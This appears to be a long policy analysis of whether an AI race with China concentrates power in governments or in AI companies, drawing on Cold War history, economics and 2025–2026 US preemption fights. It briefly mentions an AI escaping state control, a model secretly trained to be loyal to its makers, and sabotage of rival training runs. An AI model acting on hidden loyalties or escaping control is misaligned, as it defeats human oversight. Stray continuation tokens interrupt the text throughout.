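Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to have the strongest AI but has not called for a single government project to achieve this. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly and denying rivals advanced chips. It would use this lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it.

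In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei added that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He thought fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions were harder cases because they have legitimate uses in defense, so he called for great care and strong safeguards. He also thought new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, might be necessary because existing law may permit kinds of surveillance that used to be impractical.

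These limits are hard to enforce. A private developer can write them into its contracts and refuse to supply a government that breaks them, although the government may then find a more willing supplier. A developer inside a national project could not refuse. Anyone who takes Amodei's limits seriously therefore has a reason to keep developers independent of the state, at least until Congress and the courts can enforce the limits. Amodei's company also has a commercial interest in the program's chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors.

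### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several and is the most direct reply to advocates of a merger. It is a rough research note based on reasoning about incentives, with no data on past projects.

A single project would end the race among Western companies, but Forethought expects this to help less than one might think, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could slow separate companies down. A merger would also remove some useful competition, which gives companies reasons to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

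Forethought could not say whether a merger would intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead, which would leave time to pause when AI became dangerous. But the merged project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might centralize in response, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which the supply of advanced chips depends on. Politicians who had justified the project as necessary to beat China would find it hard to pause, even with a long lead.

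The findings on theft are also mixed, which complicates Aschenbrenner's argument. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more resources to defend them. But it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks, and a very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to keep trying.

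Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, though it is unsure how much. There would be no rival developer with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training a model to be loyal to its makers. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of society would be weaker in comparison. It would also work more closely with the White House, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or restricting its lobbying and media investments. But a powerful project might later ignore these policies, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

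Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing AI development is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It stresses that this is very uncertain, and favors measures that would help whether there is one project or several. Its conclusion depends partly on its belief that governments can regulate several developers well and make them secure enough. Someone who thinks regulation will fail could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer one project.

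Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, have less faith in regulated competition but don't want a national project either. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under light regulation of private companies, and the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. They rate the risks of war and of locking in a bad regime as high under a national project and medium under light regulation. These ratings are the judgment of two researchers, but they clearly describe a tradeoff in which a national project would keep AI away from terrorists while increasing the danger from governments.

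### Sabotage by rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object to the purpose of such a project more than to its organization. They argue that other states will not wait while one state tries to dominate the world through AI, because a state that succeeded would threaten their survival, and so would an AI that escaped its control. Rivals therefore have a reason to strike early, by secretly degrading a training run, hacking the project or bombing its data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and believe the leading AI powers are already in it. They also warn that a state with a monopoly on AI this powerful could use it for surveillance and make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

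They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place. The examples show that people consider sabotage when a rival is about to gain a terrible weapon, but they are little evidence that governments usually carry it out.

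If the threat is real, it is a strong argument against a Manhattan-style program. A merged project with the declared aim of reaching AGI first would look more like a bid for dominance than several companies selling software would. Keeping the companies separate would not remove the danger, since a rival might also attack a private laboratory that came close to superintelligence.

MAIM also conflicts with the security argument. Barnett and Scher explain that it requires projects secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Aschenbrenner wanted a project that no foreign state could penetrate. China might assume the worst about a project it could not see into and attack it, but if it could see in, it might also be able to steal the weights.

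A government that did not bid for dominance would still have much to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends placing data centers far from cities, giving rivals some view into them, and reliably tracking where advanced chips are. Private companies own most of those chips and data centers, so officials would need the power to inspect them and demand records. This kind of deterrence would therefore also move some authority from developers to government, though it would not put developers under the command of a single project.

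## The view that states with dispersed power compete better

Aschenbrenner's case for a merged project depends on that project building better AI than separate companies would, or guarding it better. A third group doubts this. They think a government that takes control of its AI companies will probably slow them down, and that a rival that leaves its companies alone will then overtake it. If they are right, fear of losing the race gives governments a reason to leave power dispersed.

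### Why the Cold War did not produce an American garrison state

The main historical evidence comes from the Cold War. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) examines why the United States never became the kind of society Lasswell had feared. Friedberg accepts Tilly's claim that war made the modern state. The American republic escaped this pressure for about 150 years because it had no dangerous neighbors. After 1945 it faced the same pressure as older states, but it had a long tradition of distrusting central government.

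Friedberg concentrates on the years from 1945 to about 1961, when Washington settled how to raise money and soldiers and how to direct resources into weapons, military research and supporting industries. In each of these five areas, he found that the main alternatives with serious backing at the time would have required a stronger and more intrusive government than the plan that won. In October 1945, for example, President Truman asked Congress to require a year of military training from every young man, but Congress never put this into effect. The country relied instead on a selective draft, which it ended in 1973. Proposals for the government to direct industry also largely failed, and the armed forces increasingly bought weapons from private companies instead of making them in government arsenals.

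Friedberg explains this by institutions, interests and ideas. Congress and the president shared power, so a plan for a stronger state could fail in several places. Some groups opposed taxes or controls out of self-interest. Many officials, including some of the most senior, sincerely believed in limited government. Friedberg gives institutions and ideas more weight than interests. He thinks these restraints helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union by keeping the economy inventive and voters willing to support a very long contest.

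He doesn't admire every opponent of big government. Some were segregationists and others were isolationists, and he thinks the consequences might have been catastrophic if the most determined opponents had won, because the country needed military strength as well as restraint.

Not everyone agrees that there was much restraint. According to the Claremont Review of Books, most academics believe that the United States did build a garrison state, and Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* is an influential statement of that view. The disagreement is partly about what to compare the government with. The federal government of 1950 was far larger than that of 1930, as Friedberg admits, but smaller than many influential people thought it had to become.

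The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested in 1978 that nuclear weapons explained American restraint, because they let a weak government have a formidable military. Friedberg replies that the United States could have chosen other nuclear strategies that required a much stronger state. The Soviet Union also had the bomb, and it kept a huge army and a command economy. Nuclear weapons therefore did not make restraint inevitable, but they may still have let a state remain restrained without becoming militarily weak.

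It is harder to show that restraint helped win the Cold War. There is only one case, and the Soviet Union started poorer and had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War. Its planners ran the whole economy, so its failure is better evidence against central planning in general than against government control of one technology. Central control often worked well in the areas Soviet leaders cared about most. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched the first satellite in 1957.

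Friedberg also argues that Americans resisted a stronger state largely because of institutions and beliefs that predated the Cold War. Few of them needed to foresee that their resistance would help defeat the Soviet Union. Dispersed power may have helped the United States win in the end, but Congress and public opinion had to protect it in the meantime.

### Ding on the spread of technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a different reason to doubt that a central project would win. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have so many uses that they gradually change most of an economy. Ding argues that a country's rise depends more on how quickly such a technology spreads to ordinary firms in other industries than on inventing it first and dominating the new industry around it, which is how many scholars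 think countries rise. He argues that this spread depends on having many people with the skills to adapt the technology.

One of his cases is how the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Germany had the stronger claim to lead the new science-based industries, especially chemicals, where its companies dominated the synthetic dye market. But chemicals were slow to change the rest of the economy. The United States did better at spreading machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts, which moved from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Its colleges trained large numbers of competent mechanical engineers and the profession agreed on common standards for such things as screw threads, neither of which required the country to have the world's best scientists.

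Sebastian Mallaby similarly suggested on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026) that the AI race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) also objects that talk of an arms race turns a broad source of growth into a contest in which one country gains only if another loses.

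If Ding is right about AI, a secret project would be a poor way to compete, because hospitals, factories and small software companies can't learn to use a model they aren't allowed to see. But his argument is about who uses a technology, and a central government can spread one widely. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, and federal loans then helped bring it to most of the rest. Government armories also did much to develop interchangeable parts, and their mechanics later took the methods to private firms. A nationalized AI company that sold cheap access to everyone might likewise spread AI quickly while giving the president enormous power. Ding's work therefore supports wide access to AI much more directly than it supports limits on the executive.

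### Cowen, Thierer and Gibbons

In 2026 several writers applied arguments of this kind to proposals for government control of AI. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, published in The Free Press on March 15, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that the United States would lose its lead if it nationalized AI or slowed it down, according to a summary in TBPN Digest (2026). He contrasts AI with the atomic bomb, which the government built through top-down control, whereas private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China. He adds that the best researchers earn tens of millions of dollars and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. He expects government procurement rules to ruin the companies making the progress.

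The point about pay is a convincing objection to a laboratory staffed by civil servants, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner's proposal, in which companies could keep paying their researchers while the government directed the work. Pay will also matter less if AI systems take over much of the research.

Cowen's second worry, which has little to do with efficiency, is that the government with the strongest AI could become "the bad guy itself". He calls this the biggest risk at the end of the column, in a passage he also posted on Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race* (2026). He cites the Vietnam War as an example of the United States behaving badly. He wants fast private development, careful military purchasing and some of the antiwar left's suspicion of Washington, and he admits that these don't fit together very well.

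In another post that month on Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than any administration, but that a government with no say will "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore recommends permanent, moderate interference that gives officials some control. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* also expected the government to step in, if necessary by proposing to work with a company that had already built human-level AI. If the government did step in, private development would give a country better AI without keeping control of it dispersed. Cowen's remedy might prevent a takeover, but it would also create offices and legal powers that a later administration could enlarge.

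Adam Thierer made the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and newspapers had reported that Trump administration officials and AI companies were discussing giving the public a share of the companies or their profits. Thierer rejects both full government ownership and partial stakes. He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so a country needs many firms free to try them, and he notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. He also argues that if officials chose among firms and methods, companies would put their effort into pleasing officials.

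Thierer's best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn had observed that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance gradually identifies the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter put him in charge of the board in the late 1970s, and he concluded that only abolishing it would help consumers. As an example of political pressure, Thierer cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. He fears that officials with similar influence over AI companies would use it to control what models tell people.

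These cases are good evidence that government control can protect established firms and serve political aims, but weaker evidence about international competition, because the board did not have to keep American airlines ahead of a military rival. In American technology, the government spent heavily and left most of the work to others. The Defense Department paid for the network that became the internet and was an important early customer for microchips. This history fits Friedberg's account better than Thierer's, which credits the success of American technology mainly to markets.

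Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), published in September, only partly supports this view. Gibbons criticizes the habit of comparing AI with nuclear weapons, as Energy Secretary Chris Wright did when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks the comparison hides important differences. A nuclear weapon kills when a leader orders its use, whereas a model may do its harm after release, when malicious people use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But she wants the American government to have more time and room to deal with such threats, so her argument gives little support to leaving AI to the market.

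She does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a dangerous model. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to strike first. Gibbons's point is a problem for the idea that private development disperses power, because even if five companies are more dispersed than one ministry, each may have a chief executive whom few people can overrule.

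The historian Adam Tooze also distrusts the nuclear comparison. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he complains that people choose historical parallels with reassuring endings, such as a nuclear arms race that governments managed to control. In his column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *No, the AI race is not today's "Manhattan Project"* (2026), he adds that AI is unusual because it came out of private business, from the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

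### Why the Manhattan Project worked

The Manhattan Project, still the best-known case of a government beating its rivals to a technology that looked decisive, had strong central control. An account from the Federation of American Scientists says General Leslie Groves had complete authority over the program, the president's support, and whatever money he needed, about $2 billion in all. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* emphasizes that the Army built and guarded the secret cities where the scientists worked. A private company would have had little reason to spend so much on a weapon that only one customer could buy.

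The task also suited central command. The Federation's account calls the objective "clear, unmistakable, finite, and well defined". Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* points out that much of the work was engineering and practical chemistry toward a fairly well-understood goal. Success would also be easy to judge, because the bomb would either explode or not.

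Groves's organization was more varied than its reputation suggests. Private firms built and ran many of the plants, and the project tried several ways of producing bomb fuel at once because nobody knew which would work. When scientists at Los Alamos discovered in 1944 that their first design for a plutonium bomb would fail, they turned to one that a smaller group there had already been studying. A central project can therefore get some of the benefits of competition if its leaders pay for several approaches and let people report failures.

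Nobody can say whether a dispersed effort would have done worse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942, so there was no such German program to compare with the American one. Every country that later built nuclear weapons also used a government program. The Soviet program was at least as centralized as the American one and had help from spies.

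A better comparison may be the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American agency that organized most wartime science. As Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat describe in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, the government chose the problems and supplied the money, but many universities and companies did the research. They worked on dozens of problems, such as radar and penicillin, and atomic fission was only one of the agency's programs. In a later article, Gross and Sampat (2023) argue that this is a better model than the Manhattan Project for some modern research problems, although they warn against generalizing too much from the war.

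The Manhattan Project probably succeeded because its organization suited its task. Central command works best when people know roughly what to build and mainly need land, money and labor. Parts of AI development are like this, such as building a huge data center with its own power plant. Inventing a better training method and discovering what a model is useful for are much less like this. AGI also has no agreed test that a project could use to decide when to stop. Relatedly, Lawfare argues that the metaphor of an AI race leads most people to assume there is a finish line.

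The bomb project was much worse at reconsidering its purpose. It began from fear of a German bomb, but work continued after that danger had passed, and Japan became the target. Scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion of this change, but those in power never took their proposals seriously. According to another account from the Federation of American Scientists, secrecy limited decisions about wartime use to fewer than a dozen people, and only a handful gave opinions on the long-term consequences. Defenders of dispersed power expect a central AI project to make this kind of mistake, since a single office may build what it set out to build without ever learning that the rival it feared had not been racing.

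### Scale, secrecy and theft

Scale is probably the best reason to expect a central AI project to do better than the dispersed system it replaced. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that splitting them among a hundred small companies might leave none of them able to train one. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* counters that a state project would have to bid against companies for scarce engineers and chips, and that politicians would fight over where to put its data centers. The fight over sites seems likely, but bidding would matter less if the project were formed by merging the companies, because it would take over their engineers and chips. A stronger reply is that the leading companies have already raised enormous sums from investors who expect to earn money from customers. A secret project would lose those customers and need taxpayers to replace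 the investors.

How much secrecy and theft matter depends on what a lead in AI brings. If Ding is right, a country that steals a model gains much less than its full value unless many of its firms can use it. Tight secrecy could even do more harm than the theft, by slowing the spread of AI at home. But if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, a single theft at the wrong moment could decide which country wins. If guarding private laboratories were not enough to prevent this, a country might reasonably accept a slower and less inventive project in return for better protection.

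### How quickly centralized states lose

Even if dispersed power is better in the long run, the advantage may come too late. The Cold War lasted more than forty years, and the American rise that Ding describes also took decades. Suppose that dispersed companies improve their AI 4 percent faster each year than a central project would, but that merging them would double the project's capability at once by pooling their chips. The dispersed companies would need about 18 years to catch up, so someone would choose the merger if they expected superintelligence within five years, but not if they expected a forty-year contest.

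A central project can do worse than this from the start if the best researchers leave or the merger causes a year of confusion. Cowen's argument is mainly about such immediate losses, so it is more relevant to a short race than Friedberg's is. A short race also gives a government less time to recover from a bad decision.

A lead need not end the contest, either. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Winning arms races* that a lead is worth little unless its holder has a plan it is willing to carry out. The mathematician John von Neumann favored a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union while the United States was ahead, but the country was never going to launch one. If the winner of the AI race were equally restrained, its rivals could catch up, and the advantages of dispersed power that take longer to have an effect would matter again, though the winner might not show the same restraint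 toward its own citizens.

Competition could protect dispersed power sooner if leaders believed in the advantages of dispersed power before they centralized. Some American politicians do. Congressman Brian Babin wrote in July 2026, in *Trump sees the China threat*, that the race depends on "smart policy, not government control". One success by a centralized rival can change such beliefs. Within ten months of the first Soviet satellite launch, Washington had created NASA and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, though private contractors did much of the work for both. A breakthrough by a Chinese state laboratory would probably bring similar demands for a larger government role, even if China's system proved weaker over forty years.

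## The view that the race argument strengthens companies more than the state

A fourth group concludes that the argument for "beating China" mainly helps the largest AI companies avoid limits that legislatures and regulators might otherwise set. Fear of the Soviet Union after Sputnik led to a larger American government, but many people who invoke China in the AI race want the government to do less. The group therefore thinks power will probably concentrate in these companies, with no public authority strong enough to control them.

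### Antitrust, privacy and subsidies

The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how industry and national security figures turned the race with China from an occasional talking point into a regular argument against regulation. In 2018 a photographer captured the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, brought to a congressional hearing. The notes included a planned answer to questions about breaking up Facebook, which was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

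Three years later, members of the House proposed several antitrust bills against the largest technology platforms. A lobby group that included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook replied that the bills threatened national security, partly because their limits on mergers would not apply to foreign rivals. Twelve former defense officials made a similar argument in a letter to Congress. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. None of the bills became law, but companies had lobbied against them on many other grounds.

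Opponents of privacy rules made the same argument. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could hold American companies back in a global race with China. The AI Now Institute answers that China has a growing body of data protection law, so Chinese companies can't use personal data however they like. The institute doesn't claim that this law protects people from the Chinese state.

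The race also helped to justify subsidies. A commission created by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that the concentration of AI in a few companies threatened American competitiveness. One proposed remedy was a national research resource that would give academics computing power. But the government would probably have had to rent that power from the same few companies, so the institute expected the public money to strengthen them.

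Officials did not always accept the argument. In a 2021 executive order, President Biden declared that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. But companies evidently thought the argument worked. According to *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft from before the 2024 election, Meta spent over $85 million on a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen said that policymakers who favored regulation changed their tone when he brought up China.

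### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether removing safety rules would help them. He calls trading safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if extra speed brings a lasting lead, if regulation slows companies enough to matter, and if being first improves security more than unregulated AI harms it.

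Abiri doubts that a country's lead in AI will last. On a website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, but methods spread through published models and researchers who changed jobs.

Abiri also rejects the claim that China leaves its companies alone. Since 2023, China has required security assessments before companies offer chatbots to the public, and Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot. Beijing dropped a licensing requirement before adopting these rules but kept its controls on content. Abiri adds that good regulation can help companies. He cites financial firms in Britain that tested products under a regulator's supervision and then raised more money than their peers.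 He concedes that bad regulation is expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which added over $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

This part of his case is weaker. The British firms that completed the tests may have been better businesses to begin with. And if a lead lasts only months, a delay like Baidu's could end it. Losing the lead would matter little if such a short one isn't worth much, so the argument depends mostly on how deregulation affects security.

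Abiri argues that the race argument does harm at every stage, so a country could stay ahead of China and still become less safe. In the near term, without rules on labeling, disclosure and liability, foreign propagandists can use cheap American models to deceive Americans. Within a few years, models might help small groups make biological weapons, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. In the longer term, a race to AGI would leave too little time to ensure that people can control it.

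The argument is strongest where the danger comes from a country's own models, because American rules can't stop an attacker who uses a foreign model. It also depends on which rules a government removes. Repealing a duty to test whether models can assist with weapons might help a terrorist, but repealing a law against discrimination by hiring software would not.

### The attempts to override state AI laws

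American states have written many of the country's AI rules, and legislators in all 50 introduced AI bills in 2025. That March, OpenAI told the federal government that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked it to override state laws on frontier models. In May, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

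President Trump then acted without Congress. In the executive order of December 11, 2025, printed as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he declared that the country was racing its adversaries for supremacy. To win, he wrote, AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He could not repeal state laws himself, so he told federal officials to put pressure on the states:

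- The attorney general would form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and deny those states some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them.
- Two federal commissions would look for ways to override state laws through federal regulation.
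- The president's advisers would draft a bill to override state laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure, states' own use of AI and some other subjects.

The first test came in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the state's law against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It invoked the AI race only to help justify the suit politically, in a press release quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The release tied America's success in the race to "removing barriers to innovation".

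On May 14, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a weaker law based on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that it dropped important testing requirements. The federal suit may have hurried the change, but people in Colorado were already trying to amend and delay the old law before the federal government got involved.

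Minnesota held out longer. It had banned technology that makes fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The company appealed. Such images seem unlikely to help the United States beat China, so the federal campaign evidently extended well beyond laws that affect the race.

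In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan first drafted a three-year override of state laws. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require frontier developers to undergo independent audits and report safety incidents, with duties that vary by developer size. The bill would bar states from adding their own obligations in those areas.

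Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that no federal statute had yet overridden state AI laws. On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the election to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard.

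A successful override would move authority from the states to the national government. If it came through the executive order, some authority would also move from Congress to the president, whose officials would decide which states to sue and would attach new conditions to money that Congress had provided. Developers would gain freedom and lose no authority to government, because the national government would take the power to regulate them from the states in order to use it less. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would also move some authority from developers to the national government.

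So far the transfer has been small. Colorado rewrote its own law, and other states can still legislate. A federal statute would matter more, because it would let a later president and Congress tighten or loosen the rules for the whole country.

The override can also be defended without appealing to China. Fifty sets of state rules are hardest on start-ups, as Trump pointed out in the order, so a single standard might reduce corporate concentration. But a strict national standard would spare start-ups from having to follow fifty sets of rules just as well as a lenient one.

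### Dependence on the government

Someone who expects the state to gain more power than the companies can reply that AI companies need too much from the state to control it. They need permits and electricity for data centers, foreign chips that trade policy could make unavailable, and licences to sell abroad. Many also want military contracts. A government that can withhold these may be able to command a company without passing a law.

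Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives some support to this view by measuring how concentrated each part of the AI supply chain is. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

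| Market | Score | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

The companies that sell AI to the public thus depend on suppliers they can hardly replace. Higher prices would do the companies little harm, because each input is a small part of the final cost, but losing an input could stop production. Many of these suppliers are abroad, where American antitrust law can't reach them, so Akimitsu expects governments to fight over them with export controls and subsidies. An AI company would then need the US government to negotiate for it.

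But foreign governments hold much of this leverage, and the score for model use doesn't measure how many companies could train a frontier model. Companies that depend on Washington also have a reason to seek influence there. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to gain political power.

China shows that a government can use such leverage. It has enforced antitrust law more strictly against its own technology giants, including Alibaba and Tencent, and some analysts quoted by the AI Now Institute think it did so to make them follow its industrial policy. American companies that defeat antitrust bills therefore also deny their government a way to direct them. The US government has other tools, and in June 2026 it took two leading models offline.

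### Which side captures the other

Companies capture the state when officials use public power for the companies' purposes, and the state captures companies when they build, sell or withhold AI to suit the people in power. The campaign against US state laws doesn't show which is happening, because the White House and the large companies both wanted lighter rules, and policy would probably have looked much the same whichever side was in charge.

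Disputes between companies and the state are more informative. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. The administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Its response is evidence against simple capture by companies. The request also complicates the claim that companies always want to go faster, although large companies might welcome an antitrust exemption for other reasons.

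Several other observations would help to tell the two apart:

| What to look at | If companies have captured the state | If the state has captured companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives favors | Large companies in general, whatever their politics | Companies that please the president, for as long as they do |
| What happens when a company refuses a request | It keeps its permits and contracts | It loses them or gives in |
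| Who writes the rules | Officials adopt the companies' drafts, even at a cost to themselves | Officials impose terms that the companies opposed |
| What happens when another party takes power | Policy hardly changes | The demands change, and companies obey the new ones |

The Justice Department's help for xAI is consistent with either view, since it could reflect the company's influence or its loyalty. The 2026 election will be a better test. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, so investors may have doubted that the companies' advantages would survive a change of power in Congress. But shares can fall for many reasons, and the new Congress has not yet met.

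Both kinds of capture can also happen together. A president might protect companies from state laws and public audits and, in return, expect favors for the government that no law requires. Counting repealed regulations would then make the companies look free, even though the president still had control over them that legislatures and courts had lost. Detecting this would require knowing what officials ask of companies in private and what they threaten to withhold. That is difficult when the government keeps its dealings with developers secret, and in September 2026 a watchdog group sued for records of the government's reviews of frontier models.

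## Historical evidence on whether outside threats centralize states

Much of the disagreement among the four views is over the historical claim that foreign threats make governments stronger at home. Social scientists have tested this claim using maps, tax records and the outcomes of battles. The claim fits much of Europe after about 1650 fairly well. In other times and places, outside threats have left states unchanged, weakened them or divided them, so researchers now mostly ask when a threat centralizes a state.

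The studies also differ in what they measure, with some using territory and others tax revenue. Only a few look at the balance of power between the executive and the institutions that check it, the outcome that matters most to people who fear that an AI race would damage democracy.

### War and the size of European states

In the largest test, researchers combined maps of European borders at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790 with a list of 346 wars between states, and calculated how much land changed hands between countries that had just fought each other. The chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 9 percent in 1490 to 23 percent in 1790. Comparing pairs of states, the researchers found that large states took land from smaller ones much faster in war than in peace, and that states that had already grown through war tended to grow further.

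Not every country followed this pattern. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by conquest, but France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by force, and the Habsburgs gained the core of their empire largely through marriage and bargaining.

War clearly helped to make European states bigger, but a bigger state isn't necessarily a more centralized one. Until the French Revolution, most of these states ruled their provinces through local elites, who kept a good deal of autonomy. Conquest could even save a ruler from having to build a tax system. In the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from the parts of Germany it occupied that it hardly had to raise taxes at home. The trend toward bigger states also reversed in the twentieth century, when nationalism broke up the empires. After the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia collapsed, the chance that two random places shared a state had fallen to about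 17 percent. The United States and China aren't trying to annex each other, so this evidence, though extensive, bears only loosely on AI.

### When a threat makes a ruler centralize

Tax collection is closer to what people mean by centralization. The combined yearly revenue of Europe's major powers rose from 214 tons of silver in 1500 to about 4,400 tons in 1780. England's revenue grew 78-fold, while Venice's doubled. Poland had half as much revenue as England in 1500 and a twentieth as much in 1780. Its neighbors soon divided up Poland's remaining territory.

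In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2012) tried to explain both the growth of state capacity and the differences between states. They saw a problem for the bellicist thesis, which holds that war builds states. Great powers were fighting each other in 95 percent of the years from 1500 to 1700, and wars were if anything more common in the sixteenth century than in the seventeenth, when states began to consolidate. Medieval rulers had also fought constantly without building much of a state. Gennaioli and Voth concluded that the important change was in the cost of war. Fortresses that could withstand cannon, standing armies and permanent navies made victory depend on money, and rulers had to take tax collection away from nobles, towns and provinces to raise enough of it.

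In their mathematical model, two rulers each decide how many districts to bring under their own tax officials. This is expensive, because the local power holders lose income and resist. If war comes, both rulers spend their revenue on fighting, and the winner then collects the revenue of both countries. The logic reduces to a simple rule. A ruler centralizes if

λ × Δr × V > C

Here λ (lambda) is how much victory depends on resources, and Δr (delta r) is how much centralizing would increase the ruler's share of resources. Their product is the increase in the chance of winning. V is the value of what is at stake, and C is the cost of overcoming resistance at home.

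Suppose, purely for illustration, that the stake is 100 and centralizing would raise the ruler's share of resources by 0.1. The loss from resistance is 5 in a cohesive state and 12 in a divided one.

| How far victory depends on resources | Gain from centralizing | Cohesive state (C = 5) | Divided state (C = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 | Does not centralize | Does not centralize |
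| λ = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 | Centralizes | Does not centralize |

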